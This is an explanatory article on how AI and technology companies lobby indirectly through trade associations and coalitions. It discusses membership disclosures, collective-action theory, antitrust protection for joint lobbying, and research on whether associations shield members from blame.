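# Indirect lobbying by AI companies through trade associations and industry coalitions

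## What is indirect lobbying, and who does it for AI companies?

Lobbying is the attempt to influence the decisions of legislators and officials. A company lobbies directly when its own staff or hired lobbyists argue for it in its own name, and indirectly when a group that it belongs to or funds does the lobbying. AI developers in the United States do both. Their indirect lobbying runs mostly through technology groups that are older than ChatGPT: TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). They also belong to the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general. In 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which focuses specifically on AI.

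Direct lobbying is fairly easy to trace. OpenAI has its own lobbyists and has worked with the Washington firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), and Anthropic hired three new firms between December 2025 and late January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) put lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related issues at almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. That total includes payment for work on other subjects, because firms do not have to split their fees by issue.

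Amazon applies the term "indirect lobbying" to itself. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, it counts as lobbying both its own communications with officials and advocacy by organisations it supports financially, many of which it says lobby "on behalf of the Company". It reports about $17.73 million of federal lobbying in 2025 and about $9.66 million in states and cities. It names every US organisation that received $10,000 or more from its public policy office, but does not disclose the amounts. PRI's *Payments for lobbying at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in the investor network's database, records a shareholder proposal that Amazon report the size and recipient of each indirect lobbying payment. The proposal is marked "omitted", which means it never went to a shareholder vote.

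Maggie O'Neil, a Maine representative who tried to pass a strict data privacy law, said she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, and that organisations lobbied on their behalf. Her remark appears in *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*, a Pluribus News article on the legislative fights of 2024.

### The forms these groups take

Indirect lobbying is usually done through trade associations, which are standing organisations funded mainly by members' dues. Most trade associations in the United States are 501(c)(6) organisations, named after the section of the federal tax code that exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax. A 501(c)(6) may not pay out profits to its members but, unlike a charity, it may make lobbying for their line of business its main activity.

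Companies pay to belong to a trade association. A board that often includes members' executives oversees the association, and a paid staff does the lobbying. When five software companies joined BSA in autumn 2025, the top lawyers of four of them also took seats on its board (BSA, 2025). Association Insight's directory entry *TechNet* lists that group as a 501(c)(6) with 54 staff and 2024 revenue of $15.75 million, about 15 percent more than the year before. Amazon alone reported spending slightly more than that on federal lobbying in 2025.

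An industry coalition is looser than a trade association and often temporary. Companies form one around a single issue or a shared letter. Fifteen firms, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 to promote secure and transparent technology, as The Daily Star's *Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft among 15 firms forming Trusted Tech Alliance* (2026) reported. The distinction between coalitions and associations is not always clear in practice. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, for example, is an incorporated body despite its name, and Google, Meta and Amazon all include it among the groups they support or work with.

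Other groups do not say who funds them. In July 2025 the Bloomberg reporter Emily Birnbaum described a dispute over age checks, in an article reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group hostile to the largest technology companies. Meta wanted state laws to make app stores verify users' ages, while Apple and Google, which run the app stores, wanted apps such as Meta's to do it. Three people familiar with the funding told Birnbaum that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups lobbying for app-store verification. Neither Meta nor the Alliance would say directly whether Meta funded it, though Meta said the two had collaborated. If Birnbaum's sources are right, legislators who met the Alliance were hearing in part from a social media company, which the group's name did not reveal. Groups of this kind often register as 501(c)(4)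 "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby and generally need not publish their donors.

The Frontier Model Forum is harder to classify. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are nearly all the leading US developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* describes an industry non-profit for AI safety. Applicants must show that they can build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks, and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The terms neither set out a lobbying programme nor rule out lobbying, though people sometimes describe the Forum as the industry body that does not lobby. Based on its stated purpose, the safest description is a technical body whose members lobby elsewhere.

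### The main groups

TechNet has the widest reach in the states. Founded in 1997, it calls itself a bipartisan network of chief executives and other senior executives. Pluribus News counted nearly 90 member companies, from start-ups to makers of autonomous vehicles. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 across all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, with eight regional directors, plus contract lobbyists in the states that matter most to it. By its own count, TechNet's position prevailed 87 percent of the time, though a group that often opposes bills has an advantage because bills are easier to stop than to pass. Axios reported that TechNet's top priority in Washington for 2026 was to avoid a patchwork of state AI laws.

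NetChoice is more conservative than TechNet and puts much more of its effort into lawsuits. It began in 2001 as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. NetChoice's *About Us* endorses limited government and "light-touch regulation", and mentions an award from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network of state legislators. The same page lists lawsuits against Maine, Maryland, Florida and Texas, among others. NetChoice had ten active suits on age verification alone in mid-2025, by Birnbaum's count. In *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, its policy director, Hedger (2025), told the White House science office that NetChoice works in the states, in Washington and on international internet governance.

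The Chamber of Progress makes its case to Democrats. Adam Kovacevich, the former head of Google's policy and external affairs team, launched it in March 2021 with money from Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and others, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Kovacevich told Pluribus News that he is "a pro-tech Democrat" who wants to join his own party's debate. Like its rivals, the group spends a lot of its time fighting bills, but it chooses arguments for a Democratic audience. It argues, for example, that a delivery tax is regressive or that a social media rule could hurt marginalised communities. It has a director for state government relations and another for Europe.

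Three older associations do more of their work abroad, and none has an obvious party colour.

- CCIA goes back to 1972 and campaigns for open markets, open systems and open networks. CCIA's *State Legislation* shows separate operations for US state policy, Europe and the United Kingdom.
- ITI is older still. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives its founding year as 1916 and describes work on digital trade, supply chains and technical standards for members that include Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel. Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council* puts its 2021 revenue at $20.5 million.
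- BSA speaks for companies that sell software to other companies, and it works in more than 20 markets across the US, Europe and Asia. Its members therefore care about what happens to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems made by someone else, because deployers are their customers. BSA does not oppose all regulation. Its chief executive, Espinel (2023), told a House committee that the US would have more say over global AI rules if it passed a federal law with clear requirements for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI.

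The US Chamber of Commerce differs from the other groups because technology companies are a minority of its members. The Chamber's *Technology* describes a membership that runs from small businesses and local chambers to global corporations, so far more of its members deploy AI than develop it. The Chamber works on AI through its Chamber Technology Engagement Center. The Chamber's *Our Mission* bases the center's work on the idea that every company is now a tech company.

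The AI Alliance is organized around a cause rather than a political party. IBM, Meta, Intel, Sony and Dell announced it on December 5, 2023, together with universities, start-ups and foundations. Weiss (2023) described it as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, none of which joined the announcement. Its stated purpose is open innovation and open science in AI, which suited Meta because it was then giving away the weights of its Llama models. By that description, the Alliance is more a community of developers and researchers than a lobby, but openness is also a policy position, which the four absent companies had less reason to share.

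### Members, partners and former members

No public register shows which AI companies belong to which groups. Three of the big companies publish their own lists. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* covers only the groups that get the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. Meta calls its 2025 list "representative", and Amazon applies a $10,000 threshold. A group's absence from a company's list is therefore weak evidence that the company isn't a member. Google's list also includes the Swiss embassy and a professional basketball club, so an entry shows that Google paid an organization but not always that it is a member. For trade associations, an entry can ordinarily be read as membership.

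OpenAI's and Anthropic's memberships in trade associations are known mainly from the associations' own announcements. TechNet welcomed OpenAI alongside three other companies, and later welcomed Anthropic. OpenAI joined BSA, which already included Microsoft, in July 2024 (Chon, 2024, *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*).

The table gives the latest confirmed status as of December 2026. "Listed 2025" means the company named the group in its own 2025 disclosure. A question mark means the status could not be confirmed either way.

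| Group | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Joined | Joined | Listed 2025 | Listed 2025 | ? | ? | ? |
| NetChoice | ? | ? | Listed 2025 | Listed 2025 | ? | ? | ? |
| Chamber of Progress | Partner, 2025 | ? | Listed 2025 (partner) | Left 2024 | ? | Listed 2025 (partner) | ? |
| CCIA | ? | ? | Listed 2025 | Listed 2025 | ? | Listed 2025 | ? |
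| BSA | Joined 2024 | Not in 2023 | Not in 2023 | Not in 2023 | Member, 2024 | Not in 2023 | ? |
| ITI | ? | ? | Listed 2025 | Listed 2025 | ? | Listed 2025 | ? |
| US Chamber of Commerce | ? | ? | Listed 2025 | Listed 2025 | ? | ? | ? |
| AI Alliance | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Founder; listed 2025 | Not a founder | ? | Not a founder |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member | Not a member |

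The "not in 2023" entries come from the member list that Espinel attached to the House testimony, and may be out of date. *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) noted who was missing when the AI Alliance began. Amazon is probably more closely tied to TechNet than the question mark suggests, since in 2025 it gave $50,000 to TechNet's California political action committee, which gives money to candidates, and $5,000 to TechNet's Illinois operation. The xAI column is nearly empty, which could mean that Elon Musk's company lobbies alone, or only that neither it nor the groups have made a connection public.

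The Chamber of Progress calls the companies that fund it "partners". At the launch Kovacevich said that companies would contribute money but would not sit on the board or vote on policies, and that this set the group apart from others in Washington. The group's Europe director repeated the point about voting in a reply to critics (Chamber of Progress, 2026). Reporters sometimes call the companies members instead. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) called Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz "members" in August 2025, and four months later the same outlet called OpenAI and Apple "partner companies". Partners and members both pay, but members do not always have a vote either. NetChoice told Pluribus News that its members do not vote on its positions.

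Companies also leave trade associations. Meta, then called Facebook, was one of the Chamber of Progress's first partners, but it left in 2024. The Chamber has since become more aggressive in opposing every age verification bill, including those Meta supports. Meta stayed in NetChoice, which also fights all such laws, and in CCIA, even though it failed to persuade CCIA not to oppose the bills it prefers.

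### The groups left after the Internet Association

From 2012 to the end of 2021, the Internet Association lobbied in Washington and in the states for Google, Facebook, Amazon and many smaller internet companies. It closed shortly after Microsoft and Uber left. By then its members disagreed about competition policy, one of the largest questions facing them, and a group that has to speak for all its members can do little for them on a bill when they want opposite outcomes.

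No single group replaced it. Pluribus News reported that TechNet, which has a broad membership, became one of several groups doing this work, and identified at least a dozen technology trade groups active in state capitals. Their member lists overlap heavily, as the Google and Meta columns of the table show. Matthew Schruers, who runs CCIA, compared the arrangement to "a bit of zone defense" and said there was more than enough work for several organisations. David Edmonson, TechNet's head of state policy, said it helps the industry when the groups are "kind of rowing in the same direction", though each has its own priorities. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that tracks the industry's funding of outside groups, accused the groups of all rowing against regulation under different political branding.

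Paul's description fits on many issues. NetChoice reports that it filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outside party) supporting Meta in a Washington State case about political advertising, together with the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and TechNet. NetChoice is libertarian, the Chamber of Progress is centre-left, and the other two declare no political side. TechNet reports that it issued a joint statement with CCIA, ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association on an amicus brief in Anthropic's case against the US Department of War.

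The trade groups stopped being interchangeable in the fight over age verification, where the companies' interests conflicted. Meta left one group, lobbied within another, and in April 2025 started a new coalition with Spotify and Match Group to oppose Apple and Google. The App Association, which Apple backs, ran advertisements in four states claiming that porn companies were behind the app-store bills. AI could produce more splits, since developers, chip makers, cloud providers and companies that only use the models do not all want the same law. In January 2026, Axios expected such splits because companies of different sizes and business models had already diverged in earlier policy debates.

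## Why do large companies lobby through associations?

Google, Meta and Amazon pay for trade associations even though they can afford to lobby for themselves and do so. A lack of money therefore can't explain their membership, and a lack of skill probably can't either. *Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012) drew on interviews with 60 corporate and association lobbyists and the lobbying histories of every S&P 500 company. It found that American businesses had become confident, proactive lobbyists that increasingly saw government policy as a tool as well as a threat. An association may shield such a company from blame for an unpopular position, but companies would have several other motives for joining even if they all published everything they asked for.

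### Who pays when everyone benefits

If a legislature drops an expensive rule, every company the rule would have covered gains, including those that spent nothing to fight it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that each member of a group therefore has a reason to let the others pay. In a large group, this can mean that no one acts, even when every member wants the same outcome. Small groups are more likely to act, especially if one member is much bigger than the rest.

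Suppose ten AI companies face a state bill, defeating it would save them $100 million in total, and the campaign would cost $12 million. If the savings were split equally, each company would save $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Now suppose one company is larger and would save $40 million, while the other nine would save about $6.7 million each. The large company could pay the entire $12 million and still gain $28 million, and the other nine would get their savings without paying anything.

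In general, a member has reason to pay alone if F > C/V, where F is its share of the group's gain, C is the cost and V is the group's total gain. Here C/V is 0.12, so the large company, with a share of 0.40, has reason to pay alone, but no company in a group of ten equal companies would, because each share is 0.10. Smaller members then benefit from a campaign the large company pays for, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small, without meaning it as a moral judgement. The large company can't easily avoid this by threatening to spend less, because it would lose more than any other member if the campaign failed.

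This gives the large company a reason to lobby alone. An association is useful because a company acting alone spends less on lobbying than would be best for all ten companies together. Suppose another $10 million of lobbying would win amendments worth a further $20 million to the industry. The large company would get only $8 million of that, so it won't spend the $10 million itself. If an association can get the companies to share the cost in proportion to their gains, the large company pays $4 million for its $8 million, the others pay $6 million for their $12 million, and the lobbying goes ahead.

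In practice, dues may not match benefits so closely. Olson reported that about 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its money, and that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly 50 percent of the cost. Those figures are more than sixty years old. Amazon does not disclose what it pays each group, so its list can't show whether technology associations depend as heavily on a few members.

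### Services or politics

Olson also argued that large groups that manage to organise do so by selling their members something that non-members can't have, and that their political power is a by-product. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors help with malpractice suits and a journal that most of them read. Trade associations distributed statistics, gave credit references on customers, helped to collect debts and did technical research. Olson cites one list of seventeen functions besides lobbying.

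This by-product theory explains little about the largest technology companies. Google, for example, is unlikely to join an association for its credit references. Olson did not think most industry associations depended on such services, because their industries were small enough to organise without them. Of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. TechNet has nearly 90 members, including start-ups, and services may well matter more to the start-ups.

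In *The Organization of Interests*, the political scientist Terry Moe replied that members also join for political reasons. Olson assumed that members know exactly how little their own dues change the outcome. Moe allowed for members who believe, rightly or wrongly, that their contribution makes a difference. A start-up might overestimate its influence, but a company that supplies a large share of an association's budget has good reason to think its contribution matters. In a statement quoted by Pluribus News, Meta described its memberships in political terms, as a way to join debates on matters that affect it directly.

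The two accounts imply different reactions when an association lobbies against a member's wishes. A member that joined for the services can ignore the lobbying, but one that joined for political reasons will object and may leave. The Internet Association closed after its members had disagreed over competition policy, which seems to fit Moe's account better.

Moe also gave an important role to the entrepreneur, the person who sets up a group and has to keep its members paying. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress fits that description. The companies that fund the group did not have to solve Olson's problem among themselves, because he offered them an organisation and a political strategy to fund.

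### When companies lobby together

In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) calculated how much of each industry's lobbying money came from individual companies and how much from associations. They used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001 that listed trade policy as an issue, and matched 3,448 companies and associations to industries by hand.

In most industries, either individual companies or associations did nearly all the lobbying. Individual companies did more than 90 percent of it in roughly 40 to 55 percent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations did more than 90 percent in another 15 to 20 percent.

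Bombardini and Trebbi compared these shares with two main measures of competition, which were how readily buyers switch between an industry's products and how much of its output comes from the four largest firms. Companies in more competitive industries did more of their lobbying through associations. In industries where buyers were least willing to switch, the share of lobbying that companies did alone was 3.6 to 5.7 percentage points higher than elsewhere. The gap was 18 to 27.5 points on the statistical model's underlying scale, which can go below zero and above 100 percent. The relationship became stronger when they controlled for factors such as an industry's size and geographical concentration.

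Free-riding alone would suggest the opposite, since fierce competitors ought to find it harder to cooperate. Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with a model of two domestic producers, each facing a foreign rival that makes an identical product. Each producer can lobby for a tariff on its own product, or the two can lobby through an association for a tariff on both products. A tariff on one product lets its maker charge more, but if the other domestic product is a close substitute, customers buy that instead. The producers then do better if both prices rise. They still free-ride inside the association, so it lobbies for less protection than would be best for them jointly, but if their products are close enough substitutes, they lose less this way than by lobbying separately.

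This does not give a clear prediction for AI. A few companies train most of the leading models, which suggests they would lobby alone, but many customers can replace one company's model with another's fairly easily, and that favours lobbying together. The study is also about tariffs on manufactured goods, which work differently from liability rules or disclosure requirements.

The distinction between a benefit for one company and a benefit for the whole industry carries over more safely. A company that wants a government contract, or a permit for its own data centre, has no reason to involve its rivals. Olson called such a company a "group of one". Avoiding a patchwork of state AI laws, by contrast, would help nearly every developer at once. A rich company can therefore sensibly lobby alone on some issues and through associations on others.

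### What a rich company can't easily buy

An association saves its members from collecting the same information separately, because one team can do it for all of them. TechNet, for example, follows bills in every state. Members can also compare what their own lobbyists have heard. The richest companies, such as Amazon or Google, could hire people to follow the bills themselves, so for them this is more a convenience than a necessity.

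A more valuable benefit is that companies can settle their disputes in private. If five companies ask a legislator for five different definitions of a high-risk AI system, the legislator can play them off against each other or wait until they agree. An association can work out one definition first and present it as the industry's view. However, each member gives up some control over the wording, and the compromise may be vague. When members want opposite outcomes, as Apple and Meta do on age verification, they may not reach a compromise.

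Associations let a rich company lobby alongside smaller businesses, which is the benefit it would find hardest to buy for itself. Google can't speak convincingly about what a rule would cost a ten-person start-up, but TechNet can bring in the start-up, and the US Chamber of Commerce can bring in small businesses that use AI but don't develop it. This may be why large members accept free riders. A start-up that pays little towards the lobbying still helps the association argue that a bill would hurt smaller businesses as well as a few giants.

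An association's claim to speak for a sector gets weaker as the sector gets broader. CCIA's chief executive, Matthew Schruers, told Pluribus News that "everything is part of the tech industry", because technology is now used across the whole economy. If so, the industry as a whole has few interests in common. Olson noticed the same problem in organisations that represented business in general. Particular industries were good at winning tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxes.

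### Why antitrust law allows it

Rivals who agree on a common plan normally risk violating antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring to restrict competition. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects them when the plan is to petition the government.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads had hired a public relations firm, which made some of the material appear to come from independent groups. The Court ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not cover joint attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if the aim is to destroy a competitor. It reasoned that officials need to hear what people want and that the Constitution protects the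 right to petition the government.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying the executive branch. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and large coal companies had pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held that such joint lobbying did not violate the antitrust laws, even if its purpose was to eliminate competition.

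The protection does not cover a sham, in which companies use the government's procedures themselves to harm competitors and don't care about the result. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court allowed a suit against trucking companies accused of opposing their rivals' licence applications regardless of the merits. For lawsuits, *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set a demanding two-part test. The suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. If it is, the court then asks whether the real motive was to harm a competitor through the process itself.

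An association that sincerely wants a bill to fail is therefore not engaged in a sham, however selfish its reasons. But the doctrine would not protect a price agreement that members made at a meeting on AI policy. Private standard-setting can fall outside the doctrine too. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code. The Court refused to protect them, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. That limit could matter to technology associations that work on technical standards as well as legislation.

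The Noerr-Pennington doctrine makes joint lobbying safer, but it gives companies little reason to pay for a permanent association, because it would equally protect two companies that wrote a single letter together.

### Cheap insurance

The sociologist Lynette Spillman told Pluribus News that there is no "knock-down evidence" that associations generally help their members' bottom line directly. But membership is cheap, so large companies can join any number of associations as "a sort of insurance policy".

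Spillman's scepticism comes from her study *Solidarity in Strategy*, which used archives and data on more than four thousand American trade associations, most of them outside the technology industry. She found them more collegial than cutthroat, and argued that much of their work is developing shared ideas about an industry's interests. If she is right, companies may work out what they want from government partly through the associations they join.

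*Corporate politicking, together* (2017), a study in *Business and Politics*, examines when corporations come to embrace political action and what spreads norms among them. It considers trade association ties alongside lobbying and campaign giving. Even if companies that share memberships behaved alike in politics, the memberships might not be the cause, since companies with similar interests would probably join the same associations and lobby in similar ways without influencing one another.

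Associations may still achieve something for their members, even if Spillman is right about profits. In an earlier working paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries in which firms lobbied through an association had more tariff protection than those in which firms mostly lobbied alone. They left the reason open. Protection is not the same as profit, but it is what the firms were lobbying for. How much associations change AI policy is a separate and harder question.

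The price of membership, at least, supports the insurance view. If TechNet's nearly 90 members had provided all of its $15.75 million in revenue in 2024, they would have paid an average of about $175,000 each. That is around 1 percent of what Amazon reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025. The largest members may pay several times the average, but that would still be a small expense for them, and a single bad state law could cost them far more.

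Insurance would also explain why the big companies belong to so many overlapping groups, and why they stay when a group opposes something they want. CCIA opposes the age verification bills that Meta wants, but Meta is still a member. Meta may expect to need CCIA's help on other issues.

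## Does an association shield its members from blame?

Membership would be worth more to a large company if it also let the company oppose popular laws without being blamed. In 2020, the European Union began to debate stricter limits on car exhaust emissions, known as Euro 7. Volkswagen opposed them but made no public statement, and left the lobbying to the European and German carmakers' associations. Bosch, which makes car parts, complained about the same kinds of cost in its own name, and its lobbyists met policymakers. Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels, so it could easily have done the same.

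*Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff, 2026) attributes the difference to who could punish each company. Volkswagen sells cars to the public and has outside shareholders. A foundation and the Bosch family own Bosch, and its parts business does not sell directly to drivers. A year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars and lobbied for strict targets in its own name.

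### The deniability argument

Deniability is a company's ability to disown a position its association has taken. The argument that companies value it assumes that customers, investors and staff care what a company lobbies for and sometimes find out. Few of them read consultation responses, but they can learn about them from journalists and campaigners who do.

Outsiders don't know which members of an association pushed for a position, which opposed it and which ignored the subject. Toenshoff treats an association's position as roughly an average of what its members want, weighted by the effort each puts into influencing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the position what any one member asked for. A member can say that it disagreed, and they have no way to check.

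An association also spreads blame over all its members. Even if travellers hold every airline responsible for what the airline association says, no airline looks worse than its rivals, so none loses business to them. Travellers can punish a single airline for its lobbying by booking with another, but to punish the association's members they would have to stop flying.

The association has less to fear from the public than its members do, because its income comes mainly from dues. Some members may pay those dues because the association will argue for positions they would rather not defend in their own name.

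An association is a poor way to lobby for something popular, however, because outsiders can't tell which member to thank. Companies can therefore be expected to argue for popular positions in their own names and leave unpopular ones to their associations. This probably applies mainly to companies that are large enough to lobby alone and that sell to the public in a competitive market. A local electricity monopoly, for example, has little reason to hide its unpopular lobbying, because its customers can't switch to another supplier.

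### Evidence from climate lobbying

Toenshoff tested these predictions with scores from InfluenceMap, an organisation that rates the climate lobbying of more than 450 companies and their associations from 0 to 100. A company counted as consumer-facing if at least a quarter of its revenue came from products sold to the public, buyers could tell who made them, and the company did not have a near-monopoly. About 38 percent of the companies qualified, including Apple but not the business software company SAP.

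The gap between a company's score and its associations' score was about 7 points wider for consumer-facing companies than for others, and about 5 points wider when comparing companies in the same sector. Apple, for example, scored 86, while its associations scored 64.

When a company and its associations both took a position on the same subject, such as carbon taxes, consumer-facing companies took the greener position in about 72 percent of cases, and other companies in 63 percent. Most of this tendency therefore exists even without retail customers to please. Toenshoff suggests that investors and staff partly explain it. Even if no company is trying to hide, the pattern could also arise because associations settle for what their most reluctant members will accept.

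The evidence on strategic silence, where a company says nothing while its association lobbies, is harder to explain as an effort to save money on lobbying. When associations were clearly hostile to climate policy, consumer-facing companies stayed silent in about 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for other companies. When associations were clearly friendly, the figures were about 4 and 10.5 percent. The regression results in the supplement to *Collective Irresponsibility* imply that both groups were silent in 18 to 19 percent of cases when associations were neutral. Consumer-facing companies were therefore quieter than others only when the association's position was unpopular. A company that only wanted to save money would have less reason to care which position its association took.

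These are still correlations. Consumer-facing companies may differ from others in ways that the sector comparison misses, such as having fewer emissions to defend. The data also record the subject of the lobbying but not the exact bill, so a company and its association might have taken positions on carbon taxes in different countries. Toenshoff thinks the data therefore undercount strategic silence.

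### The airline experiment

To test whether customers treat the two kinds of lobbying differently, Toenshoff surveyed 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read a short text about aviation emissions and two EU proposals, a tax on jet fuel and a stricter limit on airlines' emissions. Toenshoff varied whether they also read that one airline had lobbied against the proposals, that another had lobbied for them, and that the European airline association had lobbied against them. This made eight groups (a 2×2×2 design), including a control group that read about no lobbying.

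Respondents then imagined booking a holiday and chose between flights on the two airlines. In one choice the prices were equal, and in the other three the hostile airline was €4, €8 or €30 cheaper. The table shows how much each kind of news changed the share choosing the supportive airline, averaged over the four choices.

| Whose lobbying respondents read about | Change from the control group, in percentage points |
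|---|---|
| Hostile airline | +28.0 |
| Supportive airline | +28.2 |
| Both airlines | +38.4 |
| Association | +1.9 (not statistically significant) |
| Association and hostile airline | +20.8 |
| Association and supportive airline | +29.9 |
| Association and both airlines | +36.1 |

The result for the association alone is less striking than it looks, because respondents in that group read that there was no information about either airline's own position and so had no reason to prefer one to the other. Whether they turned away from flying is a better test, and on average the news had no significant effect on whether they chose a train instead or were willing to fly less in future. In Italy, it made people about 9 points less likely to choose a flight over a train, but also less willing to cut down on flying, so that result may be due to chance.

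Respondents blamed both airlines for what the association had done and thought less of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of how attractive the flights were fell by 0.61 points for one airline and 0.46 for the other, but they still mostly booked with these airlines.

The association also partly shielded an airline that lobbied openly beside it. The hostile airline lost 20.8 points when the association took the same position, compared with 28 when the airline lobbied alone. Most respondents assumed that the other airline also belonged to the association and so shared some of the blame.

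The association gave a silent airline much less protection when its rival spoke up. If the supportive airline lobbied publicly for the proposals, the other airline lost about 30 points despite saying nothing. It would have lost 36 to 38 points by opposing the proposals openly, so silence helped only a little. An association therefore protects its members best when every company in the industry keeps quiet.

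When the supportive airline cost €30 more, 6.5 percent of the control group chose it, compared with about 30 percent of participants who had read about the other airline's hostile lobbying. The participants weren't spending real money, and Toenshoff expects the effects on real purchases to be smaller. Still, the people who manage companies' reputations do seem to worry. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying.

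### Other ways to hide

Associations are only one way to hide political activity. Jia, Markus and Werner (2023), in *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness*, set out a general theory of why law-abiding companies hide it. They distinguish organisational concealment, such as getting a think tank to lobby for the company, from informational concealment, such as manipulating public information to hide the lobbying. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia and colleagues assumed that a company had already decided how politically active to be on an issue, and asked only how much of that activity it would hide. A company hides more when hiding raises the return it expects.

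*What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises three predictions from a model of when companies hide their political spending. Companies hide more when hiding it is easy and getting caught would do them little harm. They also hide more when trying to influence lawmakers whose support is hard to win, and on issues where they would get most of the benefits or bear most of the costs themselves.

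The last prediction fits trade associations badly, because companies mainly use them to seek benefits they share with others, but it fits front groups better. If Meta did help to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, it was paying to promote a law that would have helped it at Apple's and Google's expense. TechNet, by contrast, publishes its positions and announces new members, though outsiders can't see which members wanted a given position.

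Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021), in *Corporate Political Power*, looked at politicians' fears instead of customers'. A politician who takes money from a disgraced company may share its disgrace, and so has reason to prefer contacts that are harder to trace. The paper compared S&P 500 companies' spending on campaign contributions, which name the recipient, with their spending on lobbying, where disclosures rarely show which politicians a company approached. Between 1999 and 2009, the share going to campaign contributions was about 25 percent higher at companies with good reputations than at companies with bad ones (one standard deviation above and below the average).

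Researchers checked 17,314 campaign contributions from chief executives and found that about 13 percent of the disclosures gave no employer or a misleading one. One campaign listed Steve Ballmer, who was then running Microsoft, as chief executive of the Business Software Alliance.

The spending data don't directly cover associations, and they class a company's own lobbying as one of the less traceable methods. Shanor and colleagues call shifts towards collective lobbying "so untraceable as to be unobservable", but they doubt that collective lobbying is central to most companies' politics, because companies do most of their political work alone, rivals struggle to agree, and most industry associations don't focus on politics. The last reason doesn't apply to TechNet or NetChoice.

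### What exposure costs

If secrecy protects companies, losing it should hurt them. In *Going Dark*, Guedhami, Knill and colleagues (2025) studied three leaks of secret donor lists. The leaks exposed 165 companies that had given to the American Legislative Exchange Council, 56 that had given to a Republican governors' policy group, and 16 with links to Americans for Job Security, which had spent $15 million on advertisements attacking Barack Obama. Guedhami and colleagues tracked each company's Tobin's Q, roughly its market value divided by the book value of its assets, for two years before and after the leak.

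Tobin's Q rose by 3.7 percent for donors to the first two groups combined, relative to companies that the leaks had not exposed. It fell by 14.4 percent for companies linked to Americans for Job Security. Exposure seems to have been harmless or even useful when the group supported allies, and harmful when it attacked an opponent.

The fall is weak evidence, though. It rests on 16 companies, seven of which were linked only through a board member's donation. That leak came in October 2019, so the pandemic covered most of the next two years and affected companies very unevenly. Americans for Job Security was a 501(c)(6), like most trade associations, but its donors were paying for election advertisements. Ordinary membership in CCIA or ITI is much less provocative, and companies often disclose it.

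A German case is closer to ordinary membership. In late November 2025, Die Familienunternehmer, an association of family businesses, said it would stop excluding the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland from its events. *How poor governance and opacity in business associations can blindside member companies* (Zinnbauer, 2025) describes how journalists then started calling companies to ask whether they were members. Those that replied said they had known nothing about the decision. The drugstore chain Rossmann, the drinks maker Fritz-Kola and the shoe retailer Deichmann announced they were leaving, and within days the association reversed its decision and apologised.

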